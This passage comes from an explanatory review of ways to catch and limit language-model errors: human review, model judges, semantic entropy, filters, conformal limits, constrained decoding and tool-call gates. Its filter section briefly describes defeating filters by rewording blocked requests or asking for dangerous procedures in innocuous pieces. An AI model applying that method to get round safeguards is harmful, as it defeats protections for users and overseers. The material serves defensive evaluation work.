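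The predicted trend is harder to establish. A proper test would give similar people a weaker and a stronger model and compare how often they accept each model's errors, and none of the experiments above did this. Human review at He and colleagues' company fell while the models improved, but the workload rose at the same time. Among changes from the same month, after adjusting for author and size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to receive a human review. That points to overload more than to special trust in AI code. In any case, overreliance does not require high accuracy, as the experiment with the usually wrong model shows.

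Even if the prediction is right, the total number of missed errors may fall. Suppose a model's error rate drops from 10% to 1%, and its users, now more trusting, catch 10% of the errors instead of 50% (invented figures). Out of 1,000 outputs, 9 errors would go undetected, compared with 50 before. The danger is that an organisation keeps treating human review as a strong second safeguard after reviewers have become much worse at catching errors, and gives the system more serious work on that basis.

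### What makes review work better

Directing reviewers' attention to doubtful cases has had the clearest success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. The design partly resembles that of Qazi and colleagues, but here both groups faced the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green accuracy rating derived from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which of the two cues helped, and a green light on a wrong answer could make physicians more likely to accept it.

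General warnings seem to help less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

Clinicians in one randomized trial scored no higher when they had to answer independently before seeing the AI's analysis, a possible remedy for automation bias, than when they saw the analysis first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses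 and next steps.

This trial is a poor test of error catching, because the AI scored 87% by itself and the researchers planted no errors. With an AI this accurate, a procedure that encourages clinicians to defer to it will tend to raise their scores. The trial also showed that the procedure was flawed, because when clinicians answered first, the AI received their answers along with the case. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The two opinions are independent only if the AI and the clinician each commit to an answer without access to the other's.

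People defer more when claims are hard to verify, so placing sources beside them should help. But the reader still has to open the source and compare it with the claim. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a study of 77 people who used a model with planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. A link would probably not help such readers much. Explanations from the model are a poor substitute for sources, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

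Another proposal is to plant known errors at random among the outputs that people review, mainly to measure what share of errors they catch. Suppose a company plants 40 errors and its reviewers find 30 of them, along with 60 genuine errors. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones, the reviewers catch about 75% of both, so there were about 80 genuine errors and the reviewers missed about 20. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find when genuine ones are rare, but whether this keeps them alert needs to be tested in a trial. The company must also remove any planted errors that the reviewers miss.

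Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
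|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists still reached the right answer more than twice as often as the beginners, but they erred in more than half of those cases. When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so an employer who looked only at those cases would have little idea which reviewers to trust.

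### Where human review adds value

Review adds most when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, as a lawyer does after looking up each citation. In Everett and colleagues' study, the clinicians and the AI read the same written cases, and the clinicians scored no better with the AI's help than the AI did alone. A physician who can examine the patient and ask further questions has more to contribute. Bean and colleagues' results show how much worse a model performs when it isn't given the facts it needs.

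Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging than evidence from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted medical consultations. Physicians' notes from these consultations did not differ significantly from notes made without PreA in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. However, the comparison could easily miss an occasional copied error, because it tested for systematic differences between the notes, and the researchers had not planted any errors for the physicians to catch.

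## Checks made by other models, and statistical limits on error

Human review is slow, so companies increasingly use a model for the first check, as did the software company studied by He and colleagues. A model takes seconds and can check ordinary prose, which rarely has an exact test. But it generates its verdict the same way as any other output, so the verdict can also be wrong.

### When a model reviews its own answer

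Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested self-checking as a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a problem and proposes a solution.
2. In a separate query, GPT-4 receives the problem with that solution and decides whether the solution is right.
3. If GPT-4 accepts the solution, the program returns it.
4. If not, the program adds the solution and GPT-4's criticism to the prompt and starts again, for up to 15 rounds.

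Many researchers expected such loops to help because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, linked points must have different colours, and a checker only has to look at each link once. Stechly and colleagues doubted that language models have this advantage, because they may recall similar text instead of carrying out the check.

They used 100 problems from each of four tasks: graph colouring, the Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24), Blocksworld (plan how to stack blocks), and a version of Blocksworld with obscured names. The last two columns come from separate tests of GPT-4 as a checker.

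| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-checking | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Blocksworld, obscured names | 4% | 0% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Checking and revising its own answers lowered GPT-4's success rate on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, it rejected nearly every right answer and kept revising until it ran out of rounds, ending on worse answers. If the same error rates held for first attempts, about 89% of the colourings GPT-4 accepted would be wrong, compared with 84% of all its colourings. In Blocksworld, where self-checking improved results, about 25% of accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 60% of all answers. When an exact checker replaced GPT-4 as the checker, success rose on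 all four tasks.

GPT-4 is an old model, but later work also finds that self-checking repairs some answers and spoils others. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked right and wrong answers through a revision step in 29 models whose weights are public. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on school mathematics problems, even though revision turned 19.1% of its right answers into wrong ones. If a share *a* of first answers is right, and revision spoils a share *h* of those and repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones, then

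change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

Llama's gain was possible only if about 63% or fewer of its first answers were right. A model that started at 90% and changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate would lose 17 percentage points and could gain at most 10 by correcting wrong answers. A large gain for a weak model is therefore no reason to expect one for a strong model, although more accurate models may well change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

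In Zhang's tests, the wording of the revision prompt also changed how often revision repaired answers relative to how often it harmed them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the task matters too, since some tasks have explicit constraints that a model may be able to check its answer against. It also separates self-checking from revision with outside feedback, such as a failed program test. A gain from outside feedback doesn't show that the model can find its own mistakes.

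### A second model as judge

A developer can send the answer to a different model instead, just as Artificial Analysis uses judging models to grade several of its benchmarks.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models as judges of difficult mathematics. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in most of them, which gave 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. Two experts independently graded every solution. The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It counts a four-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

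The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 against the experts' grades, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. Without these aids, the best score was 0.53. The table shows results for four of the judges, using the most common of each judge's 16 verdicts. A plus sign means the judge was too generous on average.

| Judge | Agreement, with marking scheme | Average error in points | Agreement, without | Average error in points |
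|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | +0.98 | 0.47 | −0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.33 | +1.58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.42 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.79 |

Across the 14 judges that graded both with and without the marking scheme, grades were about 1.5 points too high with it and 0.5 points too low without it. (An appendix to the paper reverses these directions in its description, but its formula and tables agree with the figures here.) Grading too high is the more dangerous error for anyone who uses a judge to decide what to accept.

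A marking scheme can mislead a model that judges proofs. Experts gave one solution to Problem 6 no points. Without the scheme, Kimi K2.5 gave it 0.69 points on average and listed six major faults, but with the scheme it gave full marks in all 16 attempts. Ospanov and colleagues explain that a marking scheme names the steps of a correct proof, such as using Hall's theorem, and weaker judges award the points when a wrong proof contains the same terms. Asking such a judge again doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake every time. Across all the judges, a majority vote of 16 attempts improved agreement by only about 5% over a single attempt.

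Agreement improved more when the judge first argued for each possible grade, then scored those arguments repeatedly, with most of the attempts going to the grades that looked best. Agreement for Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 0.45 to 0.63, though the best judge reached only 0.66. This procedure needs a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem.

Forty-eight solutions to six problems are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. The study also does not measure a bias found in earlier research, that models approve their own work too readily. To avoid this bias, Ospanov and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge, since they had used it to write a further set of flawed proofs.

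### Measuring disagreement between samples

When a model doesn't know a fact, its guesses tend to vary. Semantic entropy turns this variation into a warning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in 2024 as a way to detect invented facts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
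2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller language model decides whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they belong together.
3. Find the share *p* of answers in each group and calculate the entropy, SE = −Σ p ln p.
4. Flag the answer if the entropy exceeds a threshold chosen on questions with known answers.

With this grouping, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer, whereas they would count as a disagreement in a measure based on exact words.

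| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten have the same meaning | 0 |
| Eight Canberra, two Sydney | 0.50 |
| Five Canberra, five Sydney | 0.69 |
| Ten different dates | 2.30 |

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible with three samples. But if a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero and the check misses the error. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes consistency checks as suited to detecting arbitrary inventions but unable to detect errors that a model reproduces reliably. High entropy can also be a false alarm, because if someone asks for the name of any French river, ten different answers may all be right.

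Published results on the accuracy of semantic entropy vary widely. *Self-Attention as Transport* describes it as strong at detection across tasks, while *BEACON* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.595. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. *BEACON* proposes a rival detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals and reached 0.825 in its best run. A low score for the older method makes the new one look better, but the benchmark may also have contained many consistent errors, which repeated sampling would not reveal.

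The other drawback is the amount of computing required, since ten samples take roughly ten times as much as one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the entropy with Bayesian statistics and needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. Another option that takes less computing is a probe, a small classifier that estimates the entropy from the model's internal activations. *SEReDeEP* (2025) reports a loss of precision of about 10% with this method. Long answers are harder to check because one passage can mix true and false claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore scores one claim at a time, by testing whether each of 25 sampled answers supports it, contradicts it or does neither.

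### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter model sorts messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Its developer writes a policy, collects examples that comply with it and examples that break it, and trains a model, usually a small one, to score each message. The system may run the filter on a user's request before the main model receives it, on the output before anyone sees it, or on both. It blocks any message that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more forbidden messages but also more harmless ones.

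Some users try to defeat filters. Suppose a filter misses 5% of forbidden requests, and a user rewords a blocked request until it passes. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass is 64%. Filtering the output as well helps, since a disguised request may still produce a plainly forbidden answer. But a user can also ask for a dangerous procedure in harmless-looking pieces, and a filter that reads one message at a time may pass them all.

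A filter can also block answers for lack of support. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built one without training a classifier. It combines three signals between 0 and 1: agreement among three sampled answers (*A*), stability when the question is reworded (*P*), and the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied documents (*C*). The system withholds the answer if

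1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

The filter was weakest on questions whose documents contradicted each other, where it let through wrong answers to seven of the ten. GPT-4o usually chose one document and repeated its answer consistently, so all three signals were fairly high. The lowest signals Hintsanen reports for these cases, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give a score of 0.54, just under the limit.

A simple instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient removed those errors, but GPT-4o then declined to answer one of the ten answerable questions. The older GPT-3.5-turbo often ignored the instruction. When Hintsanen gave it 100 questions with no documents, it abstained on only 62, while the filter stopped all 100. Instructions and filters can therefore compensate for each other's failures, but a test with ten questions of each kind is too small to show how reliably they do so.

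### Why error rates cannot be multiplied

It is tempting to stack these checks. If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong outputs, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. But developers train most large models on much of the same public text. If that text often repeats a falsehood, a model may generate it, a second model may approve it, and a third may approve it as well. For two checkers that each miss a share *m* of the errors, with a correlation of ρ between their misses,

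share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that the two checkers' misses are unrelated, and 1 means that both miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses 10% of errors (*m*) and the correlation (ρ) is 0.39, the pair misses 4.5% of errors, more than four times the 1% that comes from multiplying the two miss rates.

That correlation is a measured one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, whereas independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. A standard formula converts such a correlation into the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally noisy:

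effective judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

If the correlation between judges is ρ, a company can never get the equivalent of more than 1/ρ independent judges, however many it adds. At a correlation of 0.39, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

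Shared training probably explains only part of why judges make the same errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product labels, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Related models fail together more often, but unrelated ones still share many failures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Some items may simply be hard for every judge, or have a wrong answer key. Judges can also share a bias toward one label. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the wrong verdicts were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of the items in the full test.

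Panels still have some value, since the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, but a unanimous verdict is not close to proof. Ospanov and colleagues found that, with the marking scheme, their judges' grades correlated more strongly with one another (0.64 on average) than with the experts' grades (0.50). For a legal citation, searching a case database is a better second check than adding a tenth model, because the search fails for different reasons.

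### A statistical limit on false claims

None of these checks shows how often an accepted answer will be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method older than language models, can limit that error rate without assuming that the checker is accurate. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to factual claims in 2024. Their method divides an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those that score too low. The scores can come from any source, such as the model's own estimate or the share of other sampled answers that support the claim.

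Suppose a model writes four sentences about Marie Curie (the scores are invented):

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.97 | Yes |
| She won Nobel Prizes in two sciences | 0.92 | Yes |
| She won her first Nobel Prize in 1905 | 0.71 | No, in 1903 |
| Her daughter Irène also won one | 0.58 | Yes |

If the system keeps only claims that score above 0.71, everything left is true. With any lower cutoff, the false date stays in. This answer's personal cutoff is therefore 0.71. To find a cutoff for future answers, the developer does the following:

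1. Collect 99 answers to questions like those users will ask, and have people check every claim in them.
2. Find the personal cutoff of each answer, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if it has none.
3. Sort the 99 cutoffs and take the 90th smallest.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim that does not score above that value.

The guarantee depends on how the new answer's own cutoff, which is unknown, ranks among the others. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its answer's cutoff is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability at least 90/100, it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the others. The common cutoff is then strict enough that every remaining claim is true. If the 90th smallest cutoff were 0.80, the system would keep the first two claims about Curie and delete the others.

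With *n* calibration answers and a permitted failure rate of α, the developer takes the cutoff in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the system then has to delete more content.

The 90% is an average over questions, so a system could be right every time on the 80% of questions that are easy and only half the time on the rest. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. A developer who calibrates once, with 99 answers, will usually get a true rate between about 83% and 95%. With 999 answers, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

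An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claim. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out the same feature in conformal methods for abstention, which limit the chance, over all questions, answered or not, that the system releases a wrong answer. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, returns nothing for 800, and makes false claims in 100 of the 200 answers it does give. It meets a 90% target even though half of the answers users can read contain a false claim.

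How much content the system deletes depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. In the Curie example, deletion removes a true claim along with the false one, which is half the answer. If a model often gives its highest scores to false claims, the cutoff will be so high that little survives. Deletion can also damage what remains, for instance by removing a step that supports a remaining conclusion. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead favours whole answers whose claims have high scores together. It reports more useful answers than deletion gives at the same target, especially when the claims depend on one another.

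### When the questions change

The argument about rank fails if new questions differ from the calibration questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested this on biographies, mathematics problems and general questions. When the calibration answers came from a different source, the share of answers free of false claims frequently fell below the target on all three. This happened with more than one scoring model and several kinds of score.

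The limit can also fail when the questions stay the same but the software changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined eight small models on four tests with a fixed list of possible answers. In these tests, the method returns a set of options that should include the right answer 90% of the time. When the settings were the same in calibration and use, the set included the right answer 90.2% of the time. The rate dropped when the settings differed, for example in temperature or in quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Companies make such changes to cut costs, and an evaluation that uses the same settings throughout can't detect the drop.

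A guarantee still gives some protection if the source of questions changes only slightly. The probability of any event differs between two sources by at most their total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common. If the distance is 0.2, a 90% guarantee cannot fall below 70%. *C-GRPO* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for a model calibrated on school mathematics with a target of 88%. The model's success rate stayed above the theoretical minimum even on graduate-level science questions. But this is a much weaker result than keeping to 88%, because the minimum falls as the questions become less similar to those used for calibration.

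The remedy is to calibrate again on the new questions, which means paying people to check another set of answers. Someone must also notice that the questions have changed. A single court decision might change what users ask a legal research tool, and the conformal calculation would not reveal the change.

### Learning when not to answer

A system can also learn from examples which answers to withhold. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each. They trained a separate selector, built on the same model, to predict whether an answer to a given question was right. After calibration on 500 further questions, the system released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold of either 65% or 85%.

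For comparison, a simpler filter used the original model's own estimate, calibrated in the same way. These are the results on 2,000 new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, averaged over the two thresholds:

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's calibrated estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector answered more questions and made fewer errors among them. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the simpler filter released only two of 2,000. But the selector still withheld at least two in five of the right answers it could have given. Without calibration, the original model's estimate let through about 46 right answers per 100 questions, while the selector released only about 26.

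Terven and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to abstain, using a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers. The results varied too much between runs to establish any gain. One obstacle is that this training compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are attempts at an answer, a harsher penalty lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison does not train the model to abstain.

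The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a different set of questions. Terven and colleagues kept the calibration from TriviaQA, and the system answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43.0% of those wrong. Under their scoring rule, it would have scored higher by declining every question. Some of the errors came from the automatic grader, which had rejected right answers with unexpected wording. After a person reviewed a sample and corrected those grades, the selector's score was still slightly below zero, but too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than declining.

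## Limiting the form of outputs and the actions they trigger

People and models that check outputs miss some errors, and a statistical limit only caps how often that happens. A developer can also rule out certain errors, however unreliable the model is, by restricting what the system can produce or do. The developer can require text to follow a set form, such as a record with fixed fields, and can use a program to block an agent's forbidden actions before they run.

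### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding changes how the system samples each token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. A program adds each token to the text so far and works out whether any continuation could still end in a valid string.
3. The program sets the probability of every token that fails this test to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and the system samples a token from them.

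If v(t) is 1 for a token that passes the test and 0 for one that fails, the new probability of token *t* is

p(t) v(t) / Σ p(u) v(u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The token that ends the output passes only when the string is already valid, so any output that reaches its own end has the right form. An output that hits a length or time limit first may break off in the middle.

An ordinary parser can't do step 2 without changes, because it checks whether a finished string follows a grammar and would reject a valid record that is only half written. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a further difficulty. A model's tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols, and one token may cover several symbols or only part of one.

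Suppose a clinic uses a model to turn doctors' notes into records that each list a drug, a dose and a unit. The dose can be any number, but the unit must be "mg" or "ml". A note prescribes 250 mg of amoxicillin, and the model is about to fill in the unit. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each unit counts as one token.

| Next text | Model's probability | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
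| mg | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| milligrams | 0.30 | 0 |
| ml | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| tablets | 0.05 | 0 |

The record will always contain a unit that the software reading it can process. But if the model wrote 2,500 in the dose field instead of 250, the record would still be valid. A maximum dose for each drug would catch that mistake, but not a dose of 500 mg for a patient who should have 250 mg.

A constraint can even cause an error. Another note prescribes 50 micrograms of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model writes "50" in the dose field, then gives "micrograms" a probability of 0.85, "mg" 0.12 and "ml" 0.03. The constraint removes "micrograms" because it is not a permitted unit, and rescaling raises "mg" to 0.80. The model will probably record 50 mg, a thousand times the prescribed dose. A correct record, 0.05 mg, was possible until the model wrote "50", but step 2 tests only whether a *valid*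 record is still possible. The clinic should add "micrograms" to the permitted units, along with "unclear" so that the model can abstain.

### Code that compiles

Code must follow much stricter rules of form than a three-field record. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained decoding to TypeScript, a language whose compiler checks that each operation receives the kind of value, or type, that it accepts. Only about 6% of the compile errors in the models' code were grammar errors, and the other 94% were type errors.

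In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` accepts only text. Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but does not compile. The constraint program searches for operations that would turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and lets the model continue with that. To save time, the system tests only the token it has sampled and samples again if that token fails. With the smallest model, the first token passed in 99.4% of cases.

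Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote new functions from a description, type constraints reduced compilation failures by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Enforcing grammar alone, even perfectly, would have reduced them by 9.0% and 4.8%. Generation took roughly 40% to 50% longer with the type constraints.

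The gain in working programs was much smaller, since a program can compile and still compute the wrong thing. The share that passed their tests rose by an average of 3.5% in relative terms, for instance from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval.

The experiment also did not test whether the constraints would have harmed programs that compiled without them. The constraint program did not support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only those that failed.

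In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to every program, with the same six models and ten runs per setting. Unconstrained generation produced significantly more working programs in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. At the lowest temperature on HumanEval, 82.3% of Qwen's programs passed their tests without constraints, compared with 72.3% with constraints. Even the share that compiled fell, from 98.1% without constraints to 90.9% with them.

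Biagiola and colleagues blame the constraint program's incompleteness. Like an incomplete checker, as defined earlier, it rejects some valid code, such as a function that calls another defined further down. The system can try again when a checker wrongly rejects a finished output, but the constraint program intervenes while the model is still writing, so the model has to continue with code to which it assigned a low probability. It often then kept generating until it reached the time or length limit.

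In a separate experiment with grammar rules, a constraint program that accepted all valid code improved functional correctness by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. Versions that rejected some valid code reduced functional correctness by up to 97%. Writing a complete constraint program is easy for a simple record format but hard for a whole programming language, where an incomplete one may be worse than compiling the finished code and discarding what fails.

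### Whether constraints worsen answers

Constrained decoding can distort a model's output probabilities even when the constraint program works correctly. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example. A model generates strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar says that a string starting with 0 may contain only zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, 16 that start with 1 and the string 00000. If the constraint only removed the invalid strings, each valid one would have a probability of 1/17. But the constraint has no effect on the first digit, which is 0 half the time. It then forces the other four digits to be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

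To avoid this distortion, the program would have to calculate the total probability of all valid continuations of each token. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls this generally impractical, so developers use approximations or train the model to work well under the constraint.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open-weight models answered questions in mathematics, science and logic, either freely or in one of four formats, such as JSON, a common data format.

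| | Answers in valid form | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from requesting the format in the prompt. Enforcing the format made far more answers readable by other software, but did not make them more accurate. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely first and then convert its answer to the format. This roughly doubles the amount of text the model generates.

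Asking three newer commercial models for a specific format barely reduced their performance. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise argues that the harm depends on the model's strength, and cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But strong models can still fail when a format is enforced. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4-nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, another data format, its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The placeholder was valid XML, so a format check would have passed it.

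### A program between the model and its tools

When a model acts through tools, its output is a call, such as `refund(order 1001, $40)`. Constrained decoding can ensure that the call contains an order number and an amount, but confirming that the order exists requires checking the shop's database.

A rule enforcer, also called a gate, is a separate program that intercepts a call the model proposes, looks up the relevant records and tests the call against written rules. If the call passes, the gate runs it. If not, the gate returns an error, usually with the reason, and the model can propose something else.

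Suppose a shop allows a refund only if the order exists, the amount is at most $100, and the order has had no earlier refund.

| Proposed refund | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1001, $40 | $40 order, no earlier refund | Runs |
| Order 1002, $140 | $140 order, no earlier refund | Blocked |
| Order 1003, $30 | Refunded last week | Blocked |
| Order 9999, $30 | No such order | Blocked |
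| Order 1004, $95 | $20 order, no earlier refund | Runs |

The last refund meets all three conditions and still loses the shop $75, because no rule stops a refund from exceeding the price. *ToolGuardian* (2026) states more generally that "determinism is not the same as correctness". The enforcer gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong if the rules are flawed or incomplete.

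If two requests to refund order 1001 arrive together and the program checks both before it records either, both will run, so the program has to check and record in a single step. The wording of a rule also determines what happens when a record is missing. If the refund history fails to load, "allow only if the records show no earlier refund" blocks the call, while "block if there was an earlier refund" lets it through.

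The facts must come from the records, because a customer can mislead the model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated airline customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled the case correctly in 16 of 16 attempts with a gate that read the booking database, and in at most 1 of 16 without it.

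Some calls are neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, therefore allows a proposed call, denies it, or asks the user. The permission settings that determine the outcome are layered. Some safety checks come before all other rules, and a restriction set for one task holds even where a general rule would allow the call. Asking the user brings back the weaknesses of human review, so users who are asked about every call may approve calls carelessly.

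### What tests of enforcers found

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response. For example, one rule requires the agent to ask the user to confirm a money transfer if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses are to stop, take a set action, or have the model reconsider.

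Wang and colleagues tested the language on an agent that controls a robot in household tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none. They wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks, so the result does not show how well the rules would work on a new kind of hazard. The share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13.

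The airline tests show that blocking a bad action can also help an agent finish its task. In the simulation that Reddy and colleagues used, the booking tool carries out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Of the observed failures, 78% left the database wrong without any error message. Adding four gates to block bad actions raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 new runs produced almost the same gain. The success rate of the stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

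Reddy and colleagues then audited the gates, including a fifth they had tried but left out of the main test. They counted a block as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution made the same call.

| Rule | Calls blocked | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only if the booking is eligible | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 3 |
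| No change to the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation rule. The baggage rule was wrong 95% of the time, but the overall success rate did not show this. A company that installs several rules therefore needs to audit each one.

### Rules that a model writes

Writing rules by hand takes time, so developers have tried using a model to write them. When Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 for a rule to keep a robot from pouring liquids where they could do damage, the resulting rule banned all pouring, even watering a plant. Their handwritten rule checked whether the object being poured on could safely get wet.

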